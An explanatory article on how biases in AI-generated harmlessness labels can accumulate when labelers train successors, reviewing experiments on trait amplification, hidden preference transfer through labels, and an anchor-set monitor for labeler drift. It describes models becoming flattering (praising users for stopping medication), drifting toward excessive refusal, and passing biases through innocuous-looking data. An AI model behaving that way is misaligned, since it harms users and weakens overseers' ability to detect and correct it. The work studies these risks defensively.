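# Measuring slow drift in AI-generated harmlessness and ethics labels across training generations

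## How AI labels train the next labeler, and what counts as drift

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn part of their behavior from judgments about which responses are better. Developers first paid people to make those judgments. Since 2022, they have used AI models to make some of them, including whether a response is harmful or unethical. The resulting labels help train the next model, which may then label responses for the one after it.

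A labeler is an AI model that assigns harmlessness or ethics labels; many papers call it a judge. A round is one cycle in which a labeler's labels train a model that may label the next cycle's data. Small errors can add up over many rounds if they are always in the same direction. For example, if each labeler is very slightly stricter than its predecessor about questions on medicines, no single round would attract attention, but a chatbot trained on the labels might eventually refuse questions that its developers always meant it to answer. Leniency can build up in the same way. Drift is this cumulative, unintended change in the labels that the same items receive.

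### The labeling loop

Constitutional AI set the pattern. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) developed the method at the company Anthropic to train a harmless chatbot without asking people which outputs were harmful. They wrote 16 short principles, one of which favors the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". Before the labeling began, a chatbot trained only to be helpful answered provocative prompts, criticized its own answers in light of a principle and rewrote them. Training on the rewritten answers produced a less harmful starting model for the labeling stage.

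1. The starting model generated two responses to each provocative prompt.
2. A second model, the labeler, received the conversation, one principle drawn at random, and the two responses as options A and B. The researchers recorded the probability it gave to each option, so a label could be 0.7 against 0.3 and not only a bare choice.
3. These 182,831 AI comparisons on harmlessness, together with 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness, trained a preference model, which gives any response a single score.
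4. Reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, adjusted the starting model toward responses with high scores.

People supplied the principles, a few worked examples and the helpfulness labels, but none of the harmlessness labels. The labeler in these experiments was usually an ordinary pretrained model rather than the finished chatbot, so finished chatbots were generally not yet labeling the data used to train their successors. Bai and colleagues proposed repeating the AI labeling as the chatbot changed, and noted that AI feedback would let them fully automate that process. They also warned that needing less human feedback makes it easier to deploy systems that people have not thoroughly tested and observed.

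Two years later, a team at Google reduced the remaining difference between labeler and trainee. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) used the same saved copy of a model as both the starting chatbot and the source of its rewards on a helpfulness task. Human evaluators preferred the result to the untreated baseline 66% of the time. For harmlessness, the team used a larger, separate labeler. Evaluators rated 88% of the resulting model's responses as harmless, compared with 76% for a model trained on human labels. The team estimated that AI labeling cost less than a tenth as much as human labeling, which partly explains why developers adopted it.

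AI models already help train their successors. When Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, it explained that Claude uses the document to build training data for future versions, including rankings of possible responses. Anthropic did not say in that announcement what share of the rankings come from Claude. People are still involved. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic lists preference selection and safety evaluation among the tasks of its paid workers.

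OpenAI's published method is similar. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the safety training of GPT-5. A judge model with access to the written policy filters out training examples with unsafe answers. Later, a reward model scores each response for safety between 0 and 1, and the training multiplies that score by a score for helpfulness. A slight bias in the reward model's safety scores therefore directly changes the reward. If a borderline answer should score 0.7 for safety but gets 0.6, it loses a seventh of its reward.

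### No answer key

When a model labels a computer program as correct, someone can run the program's tests. If the program fails, the label was wrong, even if many other models agreed with it. Proof-checking software can catch false mathematical proofs in the same way. Ethics labels have no such test. Suppose a labeler marks a frank answer about drug doses as the more harmful of two, although a careful reading of the principles would favor it. The preference model learns to score frank answers lower, and the next chatbot gives fewer of them. If that chatbot then becomes the labeler, it will probably favor the cautious answer too, while the training scores continue to look healthy.

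*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that AI labeling replaces the probability that a person prefers a response with the probability that an AI model does. Training then optimizes for the AI model's preferences, so a bias in them can distort the whole objective. In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyzed a simplified self-training loop in which the reward for a response is the log of the probability that the model already assigns to it. They proved that the influence of a poor starting model fades exponentially over the rounds as the loop becomes internally consistent. But the reward doesn't depend on whether the response is right, so the loop can become consistent while still being wrong.

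In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) consider human judgment the best available proxy for a moral answer key. They compare using one language model to grade another's moral sensitivity to students marking each other's homework. They see a bootstrapping problem in this, because a researcher must already know that the grader has the ability being tested.

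A vote among several models may look like a way around this. It would be, if the models made their mistakes independently. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, gave GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 the same 300 pairs of responses from a safety dataset and compared their choices with the dataset's reference labels. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.60, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical errors. A standard formula converts a panel of n judges with average error correlation r into an equivalent number of independent judges:

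n / (1 + (n − 1)·r)

For three judges and r = 0.60, that comes to about 1.4. The majority vote of the three matched the reference label on 68% of the pairs, compared with an average of 71% for a single judge. An "error" here is only a departure from the reference label, so some of the shared errors could be faults in the reference labels. On an ethical question, the correlation alone is not enough to distinguish those faults from the judges' own mistakes.

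Other studies, mostly on questions with clearer answers, point the same way:

- Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. On one leaderboard the two gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, where random guessing among the wrong options would give a third.
- Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another. The nine were worth about two independent votes. When all nine agreed they were right 90.9% of the time, while independence would have predicted 99.99%.
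- Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that AI judges give higher scores to models that resemble them, even after allowing for accuracy, and that models' mistakes grow more alike as the models become more capable.

Successive labelers in a loop are unlikely to make independent errors, because they usually share a developer and much of their data, and the later one has learned from the earlier one's labels. Hossain and colleagues trained two judges from the same base model, changing only the random seed. The two judges' errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, against an average of 0.24 between different models, and adding the second judge to the panel helped about a tenth as much as adding an independent judge would have. Using a model from a rival company may not fix this, since the three models in the safety experiment came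 from three different companies. An auditor therefore learns rather little when a new labeler agrees with its predecessor's labels.

A model that agrees with people on today's items may disagree with them on later ones if its reasons differ from theirs. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) reports that human annotators and models often reach the same moral verdict for different reasons. When asked about a weak excuse for neglecting a duty, people tended to call the excuse irrelevant to the duty, while models tended to call the surrounding situation morally wrong.

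### Four reasons for a changed label rate

Suppose a labeler marks 20% of a set of responses as harmful, and a labeler three rounds later marks 22%. The extra two points could come from drift, random noise, a deliberate change of rules, or a real improvement.

Measurement noise is the first explanation to rule out. The same labeler may give a slightly different figure when rerun on the same responses, and a new sample of responses adds more variation. This noise has no preferred direction and tends to average out over repeated measurements. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) used an AI judge to score traits such as flattery on a 100-point scale across repeated training cycles. They counted a trait as growing only if it rose by at least 15 points, to stay above the judge's run-to-run noise.

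A change of rules can greatly change the rate of harmful labels without any drift. Under OpenAI's older policy on wrongdoing, its models refused requests that too closely resembled a call for advice or instructions. Yuan and colleagues explain that the company then changed the threshold to "meaningful facilitation", meaning whether the response would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. A broad overview of how car thieves work became acceptable. A labeler that follows the new policy should label fewer responses harmful, as its owners intend.

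Instructions to human raters have the same effect. Bai and colleagues told their raters to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one when both were harmless, and the gap in harmlessness scores between two types of chatbot was much smaller than in the team's earlier work. They attributed this to the new instructions, but they had also switched to a different supplier of workers, which could also explain the change. A dated record of policies, instructions and suppliers would settle many such cases.

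Improvement in the labeler can also look like drift. Bai and colleagues tested models on 438 comparisons, each written to have a better and a worse response. Larger models identified the better response more often, and step-by-step reasoning helped them further. A stronger labeler might recognize a threat in coded language that its predecessor missed, and its harm rate would rise because it is more accurate. Nobody decided on that change item by item, so the definition of drift needs a test to exclude improvement. A change counts as improvement if people who read the item and apply the unchanged rules agree with the new label. Because this test depends on human judgment, improvement is harder to exclude than the other changes that resemble drift.

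The remaining case is drift proper, where the items and rules stay the same, the shift is too steady to be noise, and human readers do not support it. Bai and colleagues saw how such a shift can start. Chatbots that they trained too long against the preference model became overly harsh toward people who sent harmful prompts, or attached stock reassurances to most replies. This happened within a single round, so it was not yet drift, but a harsh model could pass on its harshness by labeling the next round. The researchers reduced the harshness by rewriting some of the principles, which is itself a change of rules.

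Several of these causes can act at once. For example, Anthropic's 2026 constitution replaced a list of standalone principles with a long explanation of the reasons behind them. A comparison of Claude labelers from before and after the 2026 constitution therefore mixes the effect of the rule change with the effects of anything else that changed in between.

### How a small bias adds up

A simple model shows why the number of rounds matters. Let d(t) be the accumulated shift after t rounds, in percentage points, measured from the first labeler. Then

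d(t+1) = ρ·d(t) + b

Here b is the per-round bias, the average shift in one direction that a single round adds. The carry-over factor ρ is the share of the existing shift that survives into the next round. With b = 0.5 percentage points and a start from zero, the model gives these values:

| Carry-over factor ρ | After 1 round | After 2 | After 5 | After 10 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
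| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 | levels off at 2.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 5.0 | grows by 0.5 each round |
| 1.1 | 0.5 | 1.05 | 3.1 | 8.0 | grows faster each round |

With ρ = 1, the whole shift carries over to the next round, and ten rounds add up to 5 points. With ρ = 0.8, a fifth of the shift disappears each round, perhaps because fresh human data pulls the labels back. The total levels off near b/(1 − ρ), or 2.5 points, where that loss equals the new bias b added each round. With ρ = 1.1, each round amplifies the shift it inherits by 10%, and the total reaches about 8 points after ten rounds.

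This is an illustration, not a measured law. In a real loop, b could differ from round to round, and a label rate cannot grow past 100%. A single figure for d also averages over topics, so stricter labels on medicines and more lenient ones on insults could cancel out. Results so far on the real size of ρ differ by training method. Roe and colleagues saw traits mostly persist or fade when every cycle restarted from the initial model, but often grow under continual preference training. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), a planted preference was still present after ten model generations.

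In this toy model, the three cases stand at 0.9, 1.0 and 1.05 points after two rounds. No realistic audit could tell them apart at that stage, although the first will level off and the third will keep accelerating. The total also depends on whether the shifts share a direction. If ρ were 1 and each round added half a point at random, up or down, the typical total after ten rounds would be 0.5 × √10, or about 1.6 points, compared with 5 if every shift went the same way.

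### Ways to measure it, and how precise they are

Researchers have three main tools for measuring drift. An anchor set is a fixed collection of items with frozen human labels. Developers keep it out of training, and each new labeler scores it again. A value audit puts the same moral or political questions to successive models and compares the values expressed in their answers. A fresh panel is a group of newly recruited human raters who label items in a given round, although Kilov and colleagues caution that AI-written answers now contaminate online surveys.

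Each of these works from a limited number of items or people, so each result carries some uncertainty. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the figure that an unlimited supply of similar items would give. For a rate p measured on n independent items it is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

If a labeler marks 20% of 1,000 responses as harmful, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points. An auditor needs four times as many responses to halve it. By a common convention, a difference counts as detected when it exceeds about two standard errors, which happens roughly one time in twenty from noise alone.

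Power is the probability that a test detects a shift of a given size when the shift is real. If we treat the first labeler's rate as exactly 20% and test a later labeler on 1,000 new responses, we would detect a true shift of 5 points well over 90% of the time. We would detect a true shift of half a point only about 7% of the time, barely more often than we would get a false alarm. An adjacent comparison, which sets each labeler against the one just before it, can therefore miss the drift in every round while the total shift grows. A baseline comparison, which sets the current labeler against the first, tests for the whole accumulated shift. Scoring the same items with both labelers usually makes either comparison more sensitive, though detecting a half-point shift can still require a very large set.

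The standard error formula assumes independent observations, and correlated labelers break that assumption. Ten AI judges that each vote on 100 pairs of responses produce 1,000 votes, but far fewer than 1,000 independent observations. In one such panel, Hossain and colleagues found that two sets of responses differed by 2.03 standard errors when they treated every vote as independent, just enough to count as detected. When they treated each pair as one observation, the same votes gave a difference of 1.52 standard errors, which is not enough.

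## Experiments on whether a bias grows when models train on AI output

The carry-over factor ρ determines whether a small per-round bias levels off, keeps adding up or accelerates. Researchers can roughly estimate ρ by giving a model a known bias, training a series of models on AI output and measuring the bias after each round.

### How fresh human labels limit drift

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, worked out when such a loop stays within limits. In their setting, each round adds m new examples with human labels and k new examples that the current model has labeled. The next model trains on everything collected so far. They assumed that training can push a model's bias beyond the bias in its training data by at most some amount δ, the calibration error. They then proved that, however many rounds go by, the model's bias differs from the original human level by no more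 than

δ · (m + k) / m

A simplified loop, in which each round trains only on its own new data, shows where this limit comes from. The human labels carry no shift. The AI labels carry the previous model's shift, and they make up k/(m + k) of the data. Training then adds up to δ, so at worst

d(t+1) = [k/(m + k)] · d(t) + δ

This is the recursion from the previous section, with ρ equal to the AI-labeled share of the data and b equal to δ. If models supply 80% of the labels and δ is half a point, this is the earlier case that levels off at 2.5 points. If models supply all the labels, ρ is 1 and there is no ceiling. The original Constitutional AI recipe used no human harmlessness labels, so this guarantee would not cover a loop that repeated it. The proof also assumes that people keep labeling by the same standards and that δ does not rise as the dataset grows.

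The size of δ depends partly on how the model chooses its labels. Taori and Hashimoto give the example of photographs of health workers that don't show whether the person is a doctor or a nurse. Suppose two thirds are nurses. A model that always picks the likeliest label will call everyone a nurse, and the next dataset will contain far too many nurses. A model that picks labels at random in the right proportions will keep the share at two thirds. The same reasoning should apply to borderline harmlessness items. If a labeler gives one label a probability of 0.6 and the other 0.4 on a set of similar items, recording only the likelier label will give every item the same label, while recording both probabilities will preserve the uncertainty.

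Their experiments mostly matched the theory. They trained image classifiers on data in which half the pictures showed dogs. After 90 rounds, the share of "dog" predictions had risen by only 0.8 percentage points when models supplied 80% of the new labels, and by 0.3 points when they supplied half. Accuracy meanwhile improved because the dataset was growing, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the shift toward "dog" predictions.

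Another task, in which the model labeled the gender of people in photographs of activities such as cooking, started with a much larger error. In the categories measured, about 70% of the people were female, but the first model labeled 90% of them female. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97% with mostly AI labels, and 95% even when people supplied half of the new labels. A steady supply of human labels therefore helps much less when each round of training adds a large bias.

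A bias can also grow past the limit. When Taori and Hashimoto had the language model GPT-2 complete sentences by searching for the most probable text, the average number of quotation marks in its output rose from 2.5 to 5.7 over 13 rounds, which was more than the formula allowed. When the model sampled its words instead, the number rose only from 0.4 to 0.6. They attribute the excess growth to the search method, which does not guarantee that δ is small.

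### Traits that fade, persist or grow

Roe and colleagues studied loops with no fresh human data at all. They gave open models of up to 70 billion parameters one of seven traits: a mystical, effusive tone that they called bliss, superstitious optimism, hopelessness, flattery, cynicism about human nature, pessimism about Nvidia's shares, or misalignment in the form of reckless financial advice. Each model's output then trained the next model, under one of three regimes:

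- In supervised fine-tuning, the next model learned to reproduce its predecessor's answers to everyday personal questions.
- In document training, it learned from free-form documents that its predecessor had written, a small-scale imitation of pretraining on web text.
- In direct preference optimization (DPO), it learned from pairs of answers, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected.

In the main supervised and document experiments, every cycle restarted from the same initial model, so a trait could carry over only through the generated text. Traits usually persisted or faded. Across 270 document-training trials, Roe and colleagues counted 12 (about 4%) in which the trait grew. Five involved bliss, five pessimism about Nvidia, and two misalignment.

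Growth in the supervised runs was sensitive to small changes in the setup. Superstitious optimism grew when the researchers planted it with 24 examples, but faded almost to nothing by the sixth cycle when they used 26. They also reran the cases that had shown growth, changing only the random seeds. Growth recurred in 43 of 170 reruns that reused the original model with the planted trait, and in 1 of 170 when they retrained that model as well. More data made a trait steadier without making it grow. With 250 or 1,000 examples per cycle, the bliss score stayed roughly level, and in some longer runs the trait lasted at least 20 cycles.

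Earlier work had suggested that bias growth was more common. Roe and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Wang and colleagues, who repeatedly trained GPT-2 on political documents it had generated and saw its political bias increase. That experiment covered only one kind of bias, and GPT-2, which dates from 2019, is far smaller than most of the models Roe and colleagues used.

Preference training was the exception. For each pair, the chosen answer came from the latest model and the rejected answer from the initial one. The researchers fixed this preference in advance, without anyone judging the answers, to imitate users who always prefer the newer model. When each cycle continued from the last model, bliss grew strongly and cynicism moderately, while misalignment barely rose. Superstitious optimism grew or held steady in most settings. When each cycle restarted from the initial model, growth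 mostly disappeared. Continuing from the last model was not enough by itself to cause growth, since there was no significant growth when models were continually trained on documents.

The DPO loss helps explain this result. For a chosen answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, training minimizes

−log σ( β · [ log(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)) ] )

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and π_ref is the probability under a fixed reference copy. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how close the model must stay to the reference. Training raises the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected answer's. Roe and colleagues used the model at the start of each cycle as the reference, so in the continual runs the reference changed along with the model. This limited the change within each cycle but did not keep later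 models close to the first one.

The early cycles of these runs are worrying for anyone trying to detect drift. In the bliss and superstitious optimism runs, the trait started at about the initial model's level and then climbed, in some runs to an extreme. The trait also grew when the rejected answers came from the model two cycles back, even though neighboring models at first scored almost the same. The training could evidently respond to a difference that the scores did not show.

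The reassuring results do not rule out slow growth, because Roe and colleagues counted a trait as growing only if its score rose 15 points out of 100 above the seeded model's score, at the fourth cycle or later. GPT-4o-mini assigned the scores from answers to 12 questions per trait. A steady rise of one point per cycle would reach only 6 points by the sixth cycle and would not be counted. Even with ρ at 1.1, a bias that rose one point in the first cycle would need ten cycles to cross the threshold. The 20-cycle runs are more informative, but a trait could rise 0.7 points per cycle throughout and still stay under 15. The 12 cases in 270 are therefore evidence that large jumps are rare, but they provide little evidence about whether a bias grows by half a point per cycle.

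When a trait grew, the model's writing often deteriorated visibly. In one supervised run, the model eventually produced little but lucky emojis, and in the DPO runs, sentences became very short. But some flattering models stayed fluent while praising users for stopping their medication or maxing out their credit cards. Drift in a labeler might be even harder to notice, because its output can be a single letter or probability rather than prose. Roe and colleagues recommend watching for traits that human graders tend to reward, including excessive hedging, and limiting how many DPO cycles build on one another.

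### Bias that passes through the labels alone

In the continual DPO runs, the trait was visible in the answers themselves. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, asked whether a biased judge could pass on a preference when the answers had nothing to do with it. Their procedure had four steps:

1. A neutral student model continued lists of numbers, giving five versions of each.
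2. A judge, which was a copy of the same model, computed how probable each version was under two instructions. One told it that it loved a certain animal, and the other was neutral.
3. The version whose probability rose most under the animal instruction became the chosen answer, and the version with the smallest rise became the rejected one.
4. The researchers trained the student on these choices and then asked for its favorite animal in 50 differently worded multiple-choice questions.

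The researchers trained a second student with chosen and rejected reversed. They calculated the effect size, which is the gap between the two students' preference for the target animal, from the probabilities of the answer options. In a second round, each trained student produced new number lists for the same judge to rank.

| Target animal | Supervised, round 1 | Supervised, round 2 | DPO, round 1 | DPO, round 2 |
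|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.22 | 1.92 | 13.34 | 8.24 |
| Lion | 2.26 | 3.72 | 13.24 | 9.58 |
| Panda | 1.35 | 1.92 | 1.36 | 0.18 |

A preference for cats or lions clearly passed from judge to student through the DPO labels. Compared with a control model, the student trained on labels from a judge biased toward cats moved 5.47 points toward cats, and the student trained on the reversed labels moved 7.87 points away. When the judge was biased toward pandas, the student trained on its labels preferred pandas more than the reversed-label student did on only 52% of the questions, which is about chance.

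Magistrali and colleagues describe the channel as carrying one bit per comparison, since a label only shows which of two answers won. But the judge also selected those two answers from five candidates. That makes 20 possible ordered pairs, or up to about 4.3 bits per prompt. This is still very little information, and a person who read the number lists would find nothing about animals in them.

In the second round, effects increased under supervised training but shrank under DPO. If the unchanged judge gave an equal push in both rounds, the recursion predicts a second-round total of (1 + ρ) times the first. The supervised figures would then imply a ρ of about 0.4 to 0.65, meaning that the preference accumulated but part of it was lost between rounds. The DPO figures would require a negative ρ, which suggests that the judge's push weakened in the second round or that noise affected the results,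 but two rounds are too few to tell.

The main experiment also relied on the judge's internal probabilities for whole number sequences, whereas an ordinary labeler picks one of two answers. When Magistrali and colleagues tried a judge that picked one answer, the effects were weak and often in the wrong direction. When the bias came only from the judge's instructions, the student trained on its labels preferred the target animal more than the reversed student did on 0% of the questions for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas. A judge that already had the bias from earlier training did better for lions and pandas, but still failed for cats. Hidden transfer through labels is therefore possible, but this experiment does not show that it happens in ordinary labeling.

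Hidden transfer is more consistent when the teacher supplies whole answers. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained pairs of teacher models whose opinions leaned toward opposite demographic groups, such as Democrats and Republicans. The teachers then answered 5,000 questions from each of three datasets that did not ask for opinions, including one of school mathematics problems. Smaller models trained on those answers leaned the same way as their teachers in every combination tested, including those where the students came from different model families. A team that removed every ethical question from its AI-labeled data could still pass on the labeler's leanings.

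### Why ordinary preference data moved values little

In these experiments the researchers planted the bias on purpose. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, looked at what common training datasets do to a model's values without any such planting. They took 550 value-laden questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty, from prompts that people in 75 countries had written. At many points during training, the model answered every question five times. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic. The measure of change, called drift magnitude, is a simple difference:

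M(s) = v(s, later) − v(s, earlier)

Here v(s) is the average probability of stance s across a topic's questions. If support for immigration rises from 0.30 to 0.45, the drift magnitude for support is 0.15. Bhatia and colleagues use "drift" for any such change during training, including changes a developer wants. To check GPT-4o's scoring, two of them reviewed 100 answers by hand and agreed with its labels on 92%. GPT-4o's labels also matched Gemini 2.5 Pro's on about 93% of 25,000 answers.

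Most of the change came from supervised fine-tuning, early in the process. When a small Llama model trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, most of it in the first tenth of training. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, and 62% of a sample of these were refusals, which Bhatia and colleagues attribute to the older model that generated the responses. The newer model thus picked up the older model's tendency to avoid taking a position, although nobody had compiled the dataset to teach values.

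Preference training on two widely used datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, changed models' stances much less than supervised training did. Bhatia and colleagues found that the chosen and rejected answers mostly expressed similar values and differed more in length, tone or style, so training on them did little to change a model's stance. The shifts were still larger than their description of them as minimal suggests. On climate change, one method raised the probability of support by 0.27 and another by 0.20. These shifts were smaller than the largest ones in supervised training, but much larger than the half-point bias that a drift audit is meant to detect.

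To test their explanation, the researchers wrote new pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. DPO raised support for immigration by 0.53 when the supportive answers were the chosen ones, but moved the model only part of the way toward opposition when the choices were reversed. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method, hardly changed the model in either direction. PPO's objective penalizes distance from the supervised model, which stayed fixed throughout the run, unlike the reference in Roe and colleagues' continual runs.

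Harmlessness comparisons may be closer to these constructed pairs than to ordinary preference data, because a refusal and a direct answer to the same question differ in exactly the value at issue. HH-RLHF contains harmlessness comparisons, but Bhatia and colleagues measured positions on topics such as immigration, not how readily a model refuses. The small shifts they saw are weak evidence that harmlessness labels would also leave a model's standards unchanged.

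The journal version of *Value Drifts* appeared in 2026, and in October Liu and colleagues tested what happens when the training data does take sides. They used survey questions on which two groups of Americans had different majority answers. They then built 11 training sets, in which the first group's answers made up 0%, 10% and so on up to 100% of the examples. Each set trained three models through five sequences of methods, all starting with supervised fine-tuning. The agreement score is the share of matching answers that match the first group:

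A = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ count the answers that match each group's majority. If 60% of the training examples favor the first group and A comes out at 0.72, the model has amplified the imbalance by 12 points.

That would be a typical result for questions whose meaning the training data covered. Average amplification was between 11.5 and 14.2 points in eight of the nine combinations of model and demographic attribute, and 5.5 in the ninth. On questions the data did not cover, models moved in the same direction but usually by less than the imbalance in the data. Amplification was weaker when models reasoned before answering and when training ended with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares several of the model's own answers.

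These results narrow the earlier conclusion that preference training mostly doesn't change a model's values. That holds when the training pairs express similar values, but training on a lopsided set of opinions can produce a model with even more lopsided opinions. If such a model labeled the next training set, a 60:40 split could become 72:28 and then move further. Liu and colleagues did not test that step, so continued growth is an extrapolation.

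The researchers did test whether a later training stage could remove an existing preference, which bears on ρ. A second round of supervised training on roughly balanced answers brought every model close to neutral, whatever its starting point. DPO on balanced data left models near their original preference, and the researchers needed a clear majority of answers from the opposing group to bring a strongly partisan model to neutral with DPO. If a developer corrects a biased labeler and then runs one more round of DPO on balanced labels, the model could still have most of its old bias.

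Two models with the same score may still behave differently. In one test, a prompt told models to ignore earlier instructions and give the opposing group's answer. After two-stage training, models that had been neutral throughout switched on 58% of the relevant questions, while models that had been partisan before becoming neutral switched on 5% to 7%.

### A bias that grows before general ability falls

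Serious damage from training on AI output may not immediately lower a model's scores on ordinary tests. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) found a case where bias appeared before those scores fell. They trained a small model with half a billion parameters on 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 professions. The model then wrote new versions, each continuing the first 30 tokens (words or parts of words) of a real biography, and was trained on them. Each iteration continued training the model from the previous one.

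To measure fairness, the researchers asked the model to identify people's professions from biographies and compared its success rates for men and women. The fairness gap is the root mean square, across professions, of the difference between the two rates in percentage points, so a higher figure means more unequal treatment. They measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. For comparison, they repeatedly trained a separate model on the original human biographies.

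| Further iterations | Fairness gap, AI text | MMLU, AI text | Fairness gap, human text | MMLU, human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 | 42.1 | 13.2 | 42.1 |
| 1 | 15.8 | 42.0 | 12.6 | 40.3 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 39.5 | 11.3 | 38.2 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 35.5 | 12.4 | 36.3 |
| 4 | 20.4 | 33.8 | 12.6 | 34.6 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 32.1 | not run | not run |

After one iteration of training on AI text, the fairness gap had widened by 2.7 points, while the MMLU score had barely moved. MMLU also fell with training on human text, so the loss of general ability came largely from repeated training on a narrow set of biographies. The fairness gap widened only with AI text. In this experiment, a falling MMLU score was therefore a late and poor indicator of growing bias.

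When the model wrote whole biographies from three examples, the gap rose from an initial 13.2 to 18.8 after two iterations, then fell to 13.5 after five. By then the model scored 24.6 on MMLU, roughly what guessing would give, and was also worse at identifying professions. The gap probably narrowed because the model had become worse for everyone. An auditor who compared only the first and last models would have missed the rise in between.

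Restarting each iteration from an earlier checkpoint did not prevent the gap from growing. With the 30-token method, it jumped to 17.5 in the first iteration, then moved between 14.2 and 18.3. In the preference experiments by Roe and colleagues, by contrast, restarting removed most of the growth. The figures are noisy. For nurses alone, the difference between men and women went from 8 points to 49 and then to 12 over the last three iterations. Proskurina and colleagues also used a single very small model and gave no margins of error for the overall gap, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

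### What the experiments suggest about ρ

None of these teams set out to estimate ρ, but their results give a rough indication for different kinds of training.

| Training regime | What happened to the bias | Suggested ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training on balanced answers (Liu and colleagues) | Mostly disappeared on the questions covered | Well below 1 |
| AI labels mixed with fresh human labels (Taori and Hashimoto) | Leveled off when the calibration error was small | Below 1 |
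| Restarting each cycle, with little AI text (Roe and colleagues) | Often faded | Below 1 |
| Restarting each cycle, with more AI text (Roe and colleagues) | Held roughly steady | Near 1 |
| DPO on balanced pairs (Liu and colleagues) | Mostly survived | Near 1 |
| Continual DPO that always favors the newest model (Roe and colleagues) | Often grew, sometimes to an extreme | Probably above 1 |

The last row is the least certain, because a trait can also grow with ρ at exactly 1 if every cycle adds the same push. In the main DPO runs, the rejected answers always came from the initial model, so the contrast within each pair would have widened as the trait grew. A push that increases with the accumulated shift has the same effect as a ρ above 1. Distinguishing a ρ above 1 from a constant push with ρ at 1 would require enough cycles, measured precisely enough, to see whether the growth was accelerating.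 Proskurina and colleagues' figures are too irregular to place confidently in the table.

A real labeling loop could combine several of these regimes. A company might restart from a new pretrained model, fine-tune it on a mixture of human and AI answers, and then run several rounds of preference training. The loop's ρ might be below 1 for topics that people regularly relabel and close to 1 for topics they rarely check.

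Each of the six experiments also leaves out part of the harmlessness loop, in which a model labels responses for harmlessness, the next labeler trains on those labels, and the process repeats over many generations. Roe and colleagues fixed the preferences in advance, so no model had to judge anything. Magistrali and colleagues used a judge, but kept the same one for both rounds. Bhatia and colleagues studied stages of training within one generation, as did Liu and colleagues, apart from a single step from teacher to student. Proskurina and colleagues passed on biographies rather than judgments. Taori and Hashimoto did have models label data for their successors over many rounds, but the labels were for things like dogs and cooking.

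## A monitor that re-scores a frozen set of human-labeled items

If the share of new responses labeled harmful falls from 20% to 15%, the chatbot may have become safer, or the labeler may have become more lenient. A developer cannot tell from these labels alone whether the labeler has drifted. Companies that use one AI model to score another's answers have the same problem whenever the average score changes. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) designed a monitor that uses an anchor set of human-labeled items to distinguish between the two explanations.

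### Why frozen items isolate the labeler

The difference between a labeler's score and the human label on an anchor item depends on the item, the human label and the labeler. The item and the human label never change, so if the difference changes, the labeler must have changed. A chatbot that starts writing worse responses can't cause the change, because its new responses aren't added to the anchor set.

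"The labeler" here means everything that turns an item into a score, including the scoring instructions and the software that runs the model. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared successive versions of commercial models on the same human-graded essays, and cautions that such a comparison cannot separate a change in the model from a change in how a company serves it. Anchors have the same limit, and they also miss any change that affects only kinds of items not in the set.

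In Li's monitor, new items arrive one at a time. At regular intervals, such as every fifth item, the monitor draws one anchor at random and the current labeler scores it.

### From a gap to an alarm

Let y be the labeler's score for an anchor and h the frozen human label, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap is y − h. With harm labels, where 1 is harmful and 0 is harmless, a gap of 1 means the labeler was stricter than people, and a gap of −1 means it was more lenient. The average gap then equals the signed disagreement, the rate at which the labeler is stricter minus the rate at which it is more lenient. Li's scores measure quality, so a rising gap there means more leniency.

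The statistical method needs numbers between 0 and 1, so the monitor rescales the gap:

g = (y − h + 1) / 2

Exact agreement gives a g of 0.5. Before monitoring begins, the first labeler scores the whole anchor set, and the average g becomes the baseline, q. If the first labeler marked 8 percentage points more of the anchors as harmful than people did, q is 0.54, and the monitor tests for movement away from 0.54.

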